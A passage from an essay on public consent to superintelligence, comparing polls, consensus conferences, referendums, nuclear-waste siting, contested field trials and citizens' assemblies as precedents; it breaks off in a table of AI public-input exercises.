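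Polls support that explanation. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% cited water, 18% cited energy, and 14% said that negative views of AI itself were their top concern. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it added $50, although a higher bill would not change the danger from superintelligence.

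Some opposition to data centres does seem to be about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative included guardrails on safety, extreme risks and jobs. Those guardrails would not save any water or electricity, so roughly a fifth of voters changed their answer because of how companies would build and use the AI.

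Someone who wants superintelligence can reasonably say no to a local data centre, since the company may build elsewhere and the town would keep its water, and someone who fears superintelligence can reasonably say yes because they need the tax revenue. So Harwood did not consent to superintelligence, either for itself or on everyone's behalf, and the other towns did not formally refuse it.

### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to superintelligence

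More than a billion people use AI, and many pay for it. A defender of the companies could argue that this is better evidence of consent than any poll, because what people do shows what they want. People tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast but still use chatbots for everyday tasks, and their subscriptions help pay for the next model.

People's use of AI products is evidence that they value them, but many users also want slower development. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024, and that about one adult in four uses chatbots every day. Majorities still think AI is advancing too quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 62% of adults used AI in everyday life at least occasionally in November 2025, and AP-NORC later found that 64% thought it was developing too fast. If use has not fallen since November,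 these two figures imply that at least a quarter of American adults both use AI and think it is developing too fast.

People can use chatbots and want AI development slowed without being hypocritical. One person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and slows development imperceptibly. Similarly, a driver can want stricter pollution laws without selling her car, because the laws would bind everyone, while giving up one car would make no noticeable difference. Her driving does not show that she opposes such laws.

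For use to count as consent to superintelligence, it would have to be informed, voluntary and accompanied by a power to refuse. It falls short on each condition:

- **Information:** A customer who signs up for a chatbot is buying a service that exists, and she need not learn anything about its possible successors.
- **Voluntariness:** Many people freely choose to use AI, but others use it because their job demands it. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Companies also put AI into search engines, phones and doorbells, where people may use it without having sought it out.
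- **Power to refuse:** Cancelling a subscription ends one customer's use of the product but leaves the company free to build superintelligence.

Companies could tell customers plainly that their fees would help build superintelligence. A customer who subscribed anyway would have knowingly supported the project and would have less reason to complain about it later, though she still could not have prevented it.

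Even if every AI user consented to a risk, they would have no authority to accept it on behalf of non-users. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 38% of American adults said they never used AI in everyday life. A billion users are about an eighth of the world's population, and even two billion would leave out three people in four.

### What a poll can establish

Polls can refute a claim that the public has already agreed. If a company said that most Americans supported building superintelligence as fast as possible, the 5% support in FLI's poll would be strong evidence against it, even after allowing generously for bias from the sponsor and the wording. Polls give less support to an unconditional ban. Only 30% of FLI's respondents would rule out superhuman AI forever, and many of the rest might accept it once they believed it was safe.

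The public's limited knowledge of superintelligence weakens the claim that people have considered and rejected it, since many might change their minds after studying the subject. It also makes it harder to claim that they have consented. Similarly, if a patient does not understand an operation, her doctor can neither treat a hesitant "no" as her final answer nor operate.

A favourable poll would not establish consent. Suppose that next year 70% of a well-chosen sample supported building superintelligence. That would be good evidence of what the population thought that week about the question as worded. But the poll would not inform anyone, bind a company to the terms that respondents had in mind, or give them a way to withdraw their support.

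## Participatory technology assessment and its record

Unlike a poll, participatory technology assessment gives ordinary citizens time to learn about a technology from experts before they reach conclusions, which organisers then pass to policymakers. Organisers have used it for genetic engineering, the internet, climate policy and asteroids, so it is a natural candidate for getting informed public consent to superintelligence. Lay people have handled difficult subjects well, but organisers have seldom asked them whether a technology should go ahead at all, and none of the best-known exercises could bind a government or a company.

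### From expert advice to lay panels

The practice grew out of a service for American legislators. In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. Senator Edward Bartlett told a hearing in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged by law to Congress. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Its staff produced about 750 reports and other papers in just over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

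Guston (1998) points out in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* that the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) consulted technical experts and groups with a stake in each subject, but never managed to involve the general public regularly. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a drive to shrink government. Critics had complained that its reports took too long, duplicated other agencies' work and left too little room for public input. Richard Sclove, who ran a nonprofit promoting public participation in science policy, suggested that the OTA might have had more defenders if it had involved the public.

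The Danish Board of Technology, a public body set up in 1986, held its first consensus conference in 1987. It borrowed the format from the US National Institutes of Health, which had used panels of experts since 1977 to settle medical disputes, starting with one over breast cancer screening. The Board replaced the experts with lay citizens.

### A consensus conference step by step

The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the board's own description of the procedure.

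1. The board invites about 1,000 randomly selected adults. From those who want to take part it picks 14, who differ as much as possible in age, gender, education, occupation and region.
2. The panel reads background material and meets for two weekends. Its members get to know one another, write the questions for the conference and help to choose the experts.
3. On the first public day, 12 to 15 experts address the panel's questions, which may cover the economics, law and ethics of the technology as well as the science.
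4. On the second morning, the panel questions the experts further, and the audience can join in. The panel then withdraws to write its verdict, working late into the evening to find wording that everyone accepts.
5. On the third day, the panel presents its verdict to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions.
6. The board sends the verdict to members of parliament, along with the experts' written contributions.

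According to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so that the verdict arrived in time to influence their debates.

The procedure meets one condition of valid consent, adequate information, far better than an election or a chatbot subscription does. Panellists hear from a range of experts and can question them. They also write the questions, so officials cannot easily limit the discussion to minor details. But the 14 panellists could consent only for themselves.

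### What followed the Danish conferences

By 2002 the board had held 22 conferences, on subjects from food irradiation to road pricing. Several came shortly before a change in policy. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided against irradiating any food except dry spices. The board also credits its conferences with prompting new regulation, such as a ban on using genetic tests in hiring and insurance.

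The 1987 case comes closest to a public refusal of a technology, but parliament made the decision, and it withheld money for the work without forbidding it. Members may also have had doubts before the panel met. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of parliament about the conferences and concluded that public participation helps elected institutions assess technology but does not replace them.

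Denmark may also be an unusually favourable setting. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that the potential of such conferences differed greatly between political systems, and that Denmark was especially willing to include citizens in policymaking.

### The first American panel

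The first consensus conference in the United States met at Tufts University, near Boston, in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. Universities, nonprofits and other sponsors ran it for about $64,000. Student volunteers telephoned about 1,000 random numbers and found 125 people who might take part. Nine of the 15 panellists came from those calls, and the organisers found the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse.

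After two preparatory weekends, the panellists heard 16 speakers, seven of them from business, and wrote a four-page statement. Many speakers could not stay for the whole event, so the organisers dropped the session where the panel was to question them all together. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove regretted this because panellists learn a lot by playing experts off against one another.

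Seven to nine months later, Guston and his students interviewed 37 people, including all but one of the panellists. Nobody could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had changed. The organisers had mainly wanted to test whether the format would work in America. They told the panellists about pending legislation, but the panellists chose to discuss other things. Only two people with ties to the federal government took part, and neither was a senior decision-maker.

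The panellists benefited more. Nine of the 14 whom the students interviewed said they had learned something about telecommunications, and 12 said they better understood the technological issues facing the country. Only four felt more able to influence public policy. All 14 would gladly have served again, though some stressed they wanted a chance to affect policy. Guston warned that it would be "a cruel hoax on the participants" to keep holding such panels without trying to give them influence.

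### Britain's GM Nation? debate

Britain tried something much larger in 2003, a six-week public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Campaigners had attacked trial fields of the crops, and a commission that advised the government had recommended an open process for making the decision. The official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that an estimated 20,000 people attended open meetings, most of them run by local groups, and that the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Because anyone could attend the meetings, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population. They met twice in small closed groups and looked into the subject for themselves in the two weeks in between.

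The board in charge concluded that most people would prefer caution, with no GM crops until there were further trials, firm regulation, proven benefits to society and trusted answers about health and the environment. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the board also found that people suspected the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

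More than four in five participants in the open debate opposed GM crops. The evaluators then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the population. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were undecided. The debate had mostly attracted people who already cared about the subject, which made public opposition look about twice as common as it was. But opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one in the survey, so the debate got the direction of opinion right.

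Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) record in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government had promised to take the public's views into account alongside those of its experts. In March 2004 it rejected a general ban. It opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape from the field trials and approved one variety of GM maize with conditions, but the manufacturer soon withdrew the maize. These decisions closely matched the trial results, in which the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than ordinary crops and the maize had been better, so ministers might have decided the same way without any debate.

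### A world consultation and a choice between asteroids

The Danish board later took its approach worldwide with a project called World Wide Views on Global Warming. On 26 September 2009, about 4,400 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy and voted on the same 12 questions. Organizers chose about 100 people for each of the 44 meetings to reflect the diversity of their country or region. SCNAT's *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming* reports that 91% thought it urgent to reach a global deal at the United Nations summit in Copenhagen that December. The summit ended without a binding treaty.

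World Wide Views is the nearest precedent for asking humanity about superintelligence, and it was cheaper and quicker than a world vote would be. But it included only about one person in 1.5 million. To get comparable answers from every country, the organisers also had to write the questions themselves, so participants lacked the control over the agenda that a Danish panel has.

The clearest match between a forum's advice and an official decision comes from NASA. In November 2014, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of American universities, museums and policy groups, held forums for the agency in Phoenix, in Boston and online. Several hundred people took part. NASA planned to bring asteroid material into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study, either by capturing a small asteroid whole or by picking up a boulder from a larger one. Participants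 preferred the boulder by a wide margin. According to ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), NASA's managers saw preliminary results before they decided, and in early 2015 they chose the boulder.

NASA's engineers had also been comparing the two options, so the match does not prove that the forums changed the decision. NASA cancelled the mission in 2017, before it flew. The forums still show that an agency can seek public views early enough to use them. They also show how narrow the question can be, since NASA wanted help choosing between two versions of a mission it had already decided to pursue.

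### Learning, changes of opinion and representativeness

The exercises differed greatly in how many people they reached and how much time each person spent.

| Exercise | Participants | Time for each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conference | About 14 | Two weekends and three days |
| First American panel, 1997 | 15 | Seven days |
| GM Nation?, open meetings | About 20,000 | Usually one meeting |
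| GM Nation?, closed groups | 77 | Two meetings, two weeks apart |
| World Wide Views, 2009 | About 4,400 | One day |

Evaluators agree most that these exercises help people learn. Guston cites a study which found that both the panel and its audience at a Dutch consensus conference learned about the subject. Experts at the American panel were also impressed by how well lay people could reason about policy. These findings count against the claim that superintelligence is too technical for the public to judge, although nobody has tested that claim directly on a subject where experts disagree so much.

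People do not always reach the conclusion that experts expect. After hearing the speakers, one member of the American panel's steering committee decided that there was no evidence that computers helped children learn and that putting them in every school would waste money. The panel heard the same speakers and still wanted schools connected. In Britain, the GM debate's official report concluded that people's concerns grew as they became more involved in the subject. These cases are a caution to companies that expect the public to welcome superintelligence once it is properly explained, and to campaigners who expect informed people to agree with them.

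Representativeness is the weakest point. People who give up several weekends to discuss technology are probably more public-spirited than their neighbours, and the American organisers admitted as much about their panel. A small panel can also misrepresent public opinion even if its members are chosen at random. Suppose 60% of a country opposed a technology. A random panel of 14 would have about a 15% chance of containing a majority in favour and a 16% chance of an even split, so nearly one panel in three would fail to reflect the majority. Lars Klüver, the first conference's project manager, accepts this, and writes in *The Consensus Conference* (2025) that a panel should have "wide diversity (not representativity)".

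The British organisers hoped that their 77 recruits would show whether the volunteers at open meetings were typical. The Open University reports that critics doubted such a small group could show this. The organisers then played down that claim and stressed how useful the group had been for tracking changes in people's views.

### Why influence is hard to measure and usually weak

Measuring a panel's influence requires knowing what the government would have done without it. This is difficult for NASA's choice and Britain's decisions on GM crops because technical evidence supported the same choices as the public's advice. Influence can also be slow and indirect, as when a legislator remembers a panel's argument years later but not its source. Guston therefore looked separately for effects on decisions, policymakers' thinking and participants. He found that the American panel had made a few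 officials and foundations more interested in consulting citizens but had not changed their views on telecommunications.

Sponsors often make evaluation harder by not deciding in advance what would count as success. According to Rowe and colleagues, the board that ran GM Nation? listed its objectives only after some prompting. One of its tests was whether the final report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government", which is a low standard for a debate that the government had called. The British debate's budget also did not cover a systematic evaluation, and Guston studied the American panel with a class of graduate students because its organisers could not afford an evaluation. Few exercises have been rigorously evaluated, so the famous cases may not be typical.

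The panels had weak influence because nobody had to accept their advice, and some reported too late, covered too broad a subject or lacked a powerful sponsor. The Danish conferences probably had more influence because parliament's own advisory body ran them and could time them to suit parliamentary debates. Organisers elsewhere can copy that timing, but Guston observes that the Americans could not copy the conferences' official standing.

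A panel's influence on government is not always a good sign. Goodin and Dryzek's *Deliberative Impacts* says the possible uses of such panels include helping governments test public reaction to a policy and make it look legitimate. After hearing from a panel, a government could change how it presents a policy without changing the policy itself. The policy would then look more legitimate, though nobody would have had a chance to refuse it.

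### How the Danish board lost its funding

On 15 November 2011, every party in the Danish parliament agreed to increase a reserve fund for research by 300 million kroner, and to fund part of the increase by ending the board's grant. The grant was 10.5 million kroner that year, about 3.5% of the increase. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the board, gives this funding agreement as the reason and contains no criticism of the quality of the board's work.

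Three days after the deal, the heads of similar bodies across Europe protested in an open letter from their network, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment group (EPTA 2011). They called the board a leader in public participation and asked parliament to reconsider. Parliament went ahead, and in June 2012 the board became a private foundation, which had to find outside funders for its projects and make rules to keep its work independent of them. EPTA's *Denmark* reports that the foundation merged with another participation group in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024.

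The method survived, and the foundation still works with members of parliament, but Danes lost a public body with a legal duty to involve them in judging technology. The closure also weakens Sclove's explanation for the end of the OTA, because the Danish board had involved the public for 24 years and was still abolished. For superintelligence, the danger is that a government could consult the public while convenient and abolish the process once it became awkward or the money was wanted elsewhere. A public body that had to monitor consent over many years would need stronger legal protection than the Danish board had.

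### Advising and authorising

Most of these exercises took the technology for granted and dealt with how to govern it. The American panel discussed who should have access to the internet and what rules should apply. The Danish panel on GM food in 1999 considered regulation and ethics, and NASA asked which asteroid mission people preferred. GM Nation? came closer to considering whether to go ahead, but its terms of reference required the organisers only to inform people, hold a debate and report the public's questions to the government, and ministers kept the decision.

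Practitioners can reply that it is unfair to judge these exercises by a standard they were not designed to meet. Klüver describes the consensus conference as a way of advising a parliament, and the Danish law of 1995 gave the board only an advisory role. ECAST likewise promised to give NASA public views to consider in making its decisions. There is also a good democratic reason to keep such exercises advisory. If 14 unelected people could bind more than five million Danes, the others could fairly ask who gave them that authority, as critics now ask of the AI companies.

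The reply defends the practice convincingly, but it limits what the practice can contribute to the case for consent. A favourable verdict from a panel would not authorise a company to build superintelligence, however well informed the panellists were. A panel could still help make a later decision count for more as consent. Its members could ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, question the developers in public and set out the terms on which they would accept it. A parliament could commit in advance to debating the answer and voting on it, or put the question to a binding referendum. Denmark came close to this in 1987, when citizens deliberated before parliament decided which research to fund. A government that wanted to repeat this sequence for superintelligence would have to do so while a refusal could still have an effect.

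## Votes and community consent on other hazardous projects

Several countries have let people refuse a hazardous technology. Austrians voted on a nuclear power station, the Swiss voted on genetic engineering, and towns in Sweden, Finland and Canada decided whether to host nuclear waste. These decisions are relevant to a comment on Mowshowitz's blog, where a reader doubted that any technology had ever won public buy-in first. Samuel (2024) considers a related claim in *Objection 1*, that inventors gave the world the printing press, electricity and the internet "by fiat". She replies that consulting society was hard before mass communications, and that none of those inventions threatened to wipe out humanity.

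Electorates have voted on technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, but probably never on whether anyone, anywhere, should invent something. Both technologies already existed when voters considered them, and a refusal applied only to one country or town.

### Austria's finished power station

By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, but its politicians could not agree to switch it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant. When the opposition People's Party refused to share responsibility for opening it, he put the law authorising its operation to a national referendum. On 5 November that year, 50.5% of voters voted no on a turnout of 64.1%. *The AAI-Page* (1998), published in the anti-nuclear Nuclear Monitor, calls this the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

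Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. According to Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, public opinion later moved clearly in favour of opening the plant. But both main parties had accepted that only another referendum could reverse the result, and an attempt to arrange one failed in March 1985. That month the owners agreed to wind up the company, a year before the Chernobyl disaster ended the debate. The plant never produced any nuclear power. The Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *After the referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

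Asking voters before building the reactor would have been far cheaper, but Austria could ask them afterward because an unused reactor can safely stand idle for years. Bostrom's plan to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before releasing it assumes that a finished superintelligence could be left idle just as safely.

The referendum result also reflected more than voters' views on nuclear power. Earlier polls had shown a clear majority for opening the plant. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Bayer thinks the decisive factor was that many People's Party voters who favoured nuclear power stayed at home because their party had not asked them to support it. Party loyalties would probably affect a referendum on superintelligence in the same way, particularly if a head of government campaigned for one side.

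### Switzerland's two answers on genetic engineering

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. In June 1998 they voted on an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on plants and animals. It would also have made researchers prove that their work was useful and that no alternative existed. BioWorld reports that 66.7% voted against it on a 41% turnout, so research continued without delay.

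Seven years later, another initiative proposed a five-year ban on genetically modified organisms in farming. The government and parliament opposed it. To pass, it needed a majority of voters and a majority in more than half of the 26 cantons, Switzerland's equivalent of states. Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping* reports that it won 55.7% of the vote and carried every canton.

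The two results are compatible because the 2005 ban was temporary and much narrower. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains that the ban stops farmers from growing modified crops commercially but allows field trials and the sale of modified food. Swiss voters rejected restrictions on the research itself by two to one. That is about as close as any electorate has come to giving a contested technology "strong public buy-in", although rejecting a ban is not quite the same as approving everything it would have stopped.

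Switzerland's moratorium on GMOs in agriculture was originally set for five years. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently in June 2025, and it will now last twenty-five years, until the end of 2030. The government proposed the first extension to gain time for research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Opponents of pacing AI can fairly cite this as a case where a short pause became a long one. Supporters can answer that citizens could have forced a referendum on each extension and did not. Swiss voters never had to get other countries to agree, and Switzerland could still keep its own rules after the European Parliament loosened its rules on some gene-edited plants in June 2026.

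### Finding a willing host for nuclear waste

National votes do not settle whether the people living next to a project should be able to stop it. In 1976 Swiss campaigners submitted an initiative that would have required the consent of voters in the surrounding region to build a nuclear plant. According to Swissvotes, the government objected that regional votes should not bind federal authorities carrying out a federal law. Swiss voters narrowly rejected the initiative in 1979. Sweden and Finland, by contrast, gave host municipalities a veto over nuclear waste projects.

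SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, began by looking for volunteers to host a waste repository. It wrote to every municipality in the country in the early 1990s, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). The northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå let SKB study whether they might be suitable, then voted against going further. SKB left and turned to places that already had nuclear facilities.

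One of these was Östhammar, home of the Forsmark power station, where the municipal council approved a repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7. Residents did not vote directly, but the British government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility* reports that 82% of respondents to the municipality's poll that year were in favour. Some councillors thought the decision too hasty and asked why the council wouldn't wait for a review of results from a long-running experiment, according to MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020). The national government approved the project in January 2022, about 11 years after SKB applied and some 30 years after the search for volunteers began.

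Finland moved faster. The council of Eurajoki, a municipality that already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept a nuclear waste repository, and parliament approved it the next year.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit, required both a municipality and the local First Nation to agree before it would choose a site for the country's used nuclear fuel. The process took nearly 15 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Canada lands on spent fuel repository site*, and in 2024 two areas in Ontario remained. In the south, the municipality of South Bruce voted yes with 51.2% of the vote, a margin of 78 votes, and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not yet decided. In the north-west, the town council of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to continue. The NWMO chose the northern site that November.

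Wabigoon Lake's members had studied the project for over a decade when they voted to let the NWMO begin detailed investigation of the site. The vote "does not signify approval of the project", according to the Nation's statement, quoted in Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024). Consent in stages would suit AI well, since a public could agree to research without agreeing to whatever the research produced. But outsiders cannot tell how strong Wabigoon Lake's support was, because the Nation did not disclose the count, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation consents to storage of spent fuel in Canada*.

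The United States tried to build a repository for high-level nuclear waste without local consent. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed the decision, as federal law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto within three months. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion, and the country still has no repository for this waste.

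The evidence doesn't establish that seeking a community's consent is faster than imposing a project on it, since few states have a senator as powerful as Harry Reid, and the towns that agreed in Sweden and Finland already depended on nuclear jobs. But a government can override a refusal and still save no time, as happened at Yucca Mountain.

### Two field trials

Experiments raise the question of consent earlier, before anyone has decided to use a technology widely. In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people in the Florida Keys. The males' offspring would die young, and the company hoped this would reduce the population of a species that spreads Zika and other diseases. The local mosquito control board held two non-binding votes on the day of that year's presidential election.

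Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* reports that Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224, while Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, voted in favour by 23,218 to 16,912. The two groups did not necessarily disagree about the technology. According to the Cayman Compass, the county vote was about holding a trial somewhere in the county, so a voter could have approved of the mosquitoes but wanted the trial held on another island.

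This is a small example of the boundary problem, and the board had to resolve it. If everyone's vote had counted equally, the county's 40,130 votes would have outweighed Key Haven's 643. Giving Key Haven a veto would have let 419 people deny the whole county a possible defence against disease. As a compromise, the board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, and looked for another site. The first releases took place in 2021 on other islands in the Keys, with a newer strain of mosquito.

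KFF Health News reports that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety. He may have been right, but an official who accepts the favourable vote and blames the unfavourable one on ignorance is treating only one answer as valid. Key Haven at least got the practical result it voted for.

Nobody voted on the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, a Harvard project to study whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. The researchers planned to test their balloon over Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the researchers cancel the flight. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned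 that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences".

The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, dropped the flight that spring after consulting experts and others with a stake in it, according to The Harvard Crimson (2021). It was the only flight the researchers had scheduled, and the Sámi objectors had stopped it without a legal veto. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, partly because of the Sámi objection and partly because of other setbacks, including the loss of one of the project's leading professors.

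The project's leader, Frank Keutsch, argued that even the later flight with particles would release no more than a passenger jet does in under a minute. Inside Climate News' *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* explains that the Saami Council was really objecting to geoengineering as a response to climate change. The case therefore matters for the version of the consent argument that lets research continue more slowly while the public decides. The Sámi thought that research meant to make a dangerous technology possible already needed permission, and if they were right, much of today's AI research needs it too.

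Their position has a drawback, because a harmless experiment might produce the information that people need to give informed consent. The position also gives one group a say over knowledge that others may want. A farmer in a country threatened by extreme heat had as much at stake in geoengineering as a reindeer herder in Kiruna, but nobody asked the farmer whether the test should go ahead.

### Free, prior and informed consent

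The Sámi could appeal to an international standard called free, prior and informed consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, applies it to decisions that affect Indigenous peoples and their lands. Consent is free if people give it without pressure or manipulation, prior if they are asked early enough for the answer to matter, and informed if they understand the project and its likely effects. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) treats the standard as a matter of human rights.

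A people such as the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway consents collectively, through its own institutions, so no single member can block a project. This makes its consent a useful model for superintelligence, and it answers the objection that consent is only a metaphor unless every individual gives it. But collective consent works here because the people already has institutions that its members recognise, whereas humanity has none with the authority to answer for everyone.

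Lawyers and governments disagree about whether "free, prior and informed consent" gives Indigenous peoples a veto, partly because the wording of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples varies. For most projects on Indigenous land, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent, which can be read as requiring only that they try. For hazardous waste, states must ensure that nobody stores it on Indigenous land "without" consent, which is much closer to a veto. In a 2007 case brought by the Saramaka people of Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory and consultation for smaller ones.

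The Canadian Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that supports the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, rejects the word "veto" because it suggests a power to block a project regardless of the facts and the law. Human rights law, it argues, balances a people's rights against those of others. One reply is that a government that may proceed after a people refuses is only asking for their opinion.

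A community's power to refuse a project depends largely on how hard its refusal is to override. Nevada's veto had little legal force because simple majorities in Congress could cancel it. Swedish law also lets the government overrule a municipality about nuclear waste, but only in exceptional circumstances. A right to refuse that the government could override only by proving an exceptional need to an independent court would protect people much better than a right to comment. For superintelligence, though, the override would have to be designed very carefully, because a government racing its rivals could claim an exceptional need every year.

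The standard also has limited application beyond Indigenous peoples, because it rests on their right to self-determination and on a history of governments taking their land. Most people have no equivalent legal right to refuse a dangerous project, so campaigners can use the standard as a moral model but could not rely on it in court.

### What made consent workable

Consent worked best where a known group of people could refuse a particular project and then be free of it. In Storuman, it was clear who could vote, and when residents voted no, the nuclear waste company SKB took its plans elsewhere. The residents did not have to persuade the rest of Sweden to give up on having a repository.

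Refusing to host superintelligence would not protect a country from the danger. Searching for a willing host made consent possible for nuclear waste, but it would undermine consent to superintelligence, because a company could keep asking governments until one agreed.

Voters also had something definite to judge. Östhammar's councillors could examine a design, a site and an applicant legally bound to follow the plan. Developers of superintelligence can describe a data centre or a training run in similar detail, but they can't yet say what the resulting system would do. Better safety research might reduce this problem, and agreeing to one stage at a time, as Wabigoon Lake did, would help in the meantime.

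Canada could take its time over burying its nuclear waste because used fuel can sit in pools and steel casks for decades, and the country faced no competition to bury it quickly. AI companies do have rivals, which makes a 15-year process much harder to sustain.

Compensation also helped in Sweden. In 2009 SKB agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities still competing for the repository, with three quarters going to the one it did not choose. Because the loser would get more, the payment looked less like a bribe for accepting the waste. Developers of superintelligence could likewise pay people whether or not they agreed.

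Governments could now come closest to these precedents by holding a national vote on whether to allow superintelligence in their own country. The vote would decide the matter for the country's own laboratories, but Austria's experience shows that it might decide little abroad. Austrians voted to keep their nuclear plant at Zwentendorf closed, but in 2000 a Czech nuclear power station opened at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from Austria. Protesters blocked border crossings, but Austrians had no vote on the Czech plant.

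## Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

In a national vote on superintelligence, most voters would have had no time to study the subject. Citizens' assemblies give a small group that time. Organisers choose members by lottery to mirror a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Since 2022, AI companies and governments have used assemblies and quicker consultations to find out what the public wants from AI. Some of what they heard has led to changes in products or laws. But organisers have mostly asked how AI should behave, and none of the main exercises gave participants any power over whether companies build superintelligence.

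### How the lottery works and how organisers measure opinion

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members through two lotteries. They send invitations to random addresses or phone numbers, then draw members from the minority who reply, using quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and picked 110 people. They also set a quota for how worried members were about climate change.

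Quotas correct for some kinds of people volunteering more than others. If 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, 700 of them might have degrees in a country where only 35% of adults do. The organisers would then give 35 seats to graduates and 65 to everyone else, so each graduate who volunteered would have a 5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate about 22%. The assembly would match the country on education, but its members would still all be people willing to give up several weekends. An assembly on superintelligence would probably also need a quota for existing opinions of AI, since people who already fear it or are eager for it are more likely to volunteer.

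An assembly of 100 is also much less likely than a Danish panel of 14 to misrepresent the majority by chance. If 60% of the public opposed superintelligence, a random group of 100 would have about a 2% chance of containing a majority in favour. If 52% opposed it, the chance would be about 31%, and even for a group of 1,000 it would be about 10%. A close vote in an assembly is therefore weak evidence of which side the public would take.

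The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to measure whether deliberation changes people's minds, which a vote at the end can't show. Participants answer the same questions before and after deliberating, and a control group answers both times without taking part. If support for a ban rose from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, outside events such as news stories would probably explain five points of the participants' rise, and deliberation the other ten. The comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the discussion, or show that the later opinion is wiser.

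### What companies and governments have asked

Several of the figures below for company exercises come from Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What the sponsor did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Held two smaller forums on generative AI |
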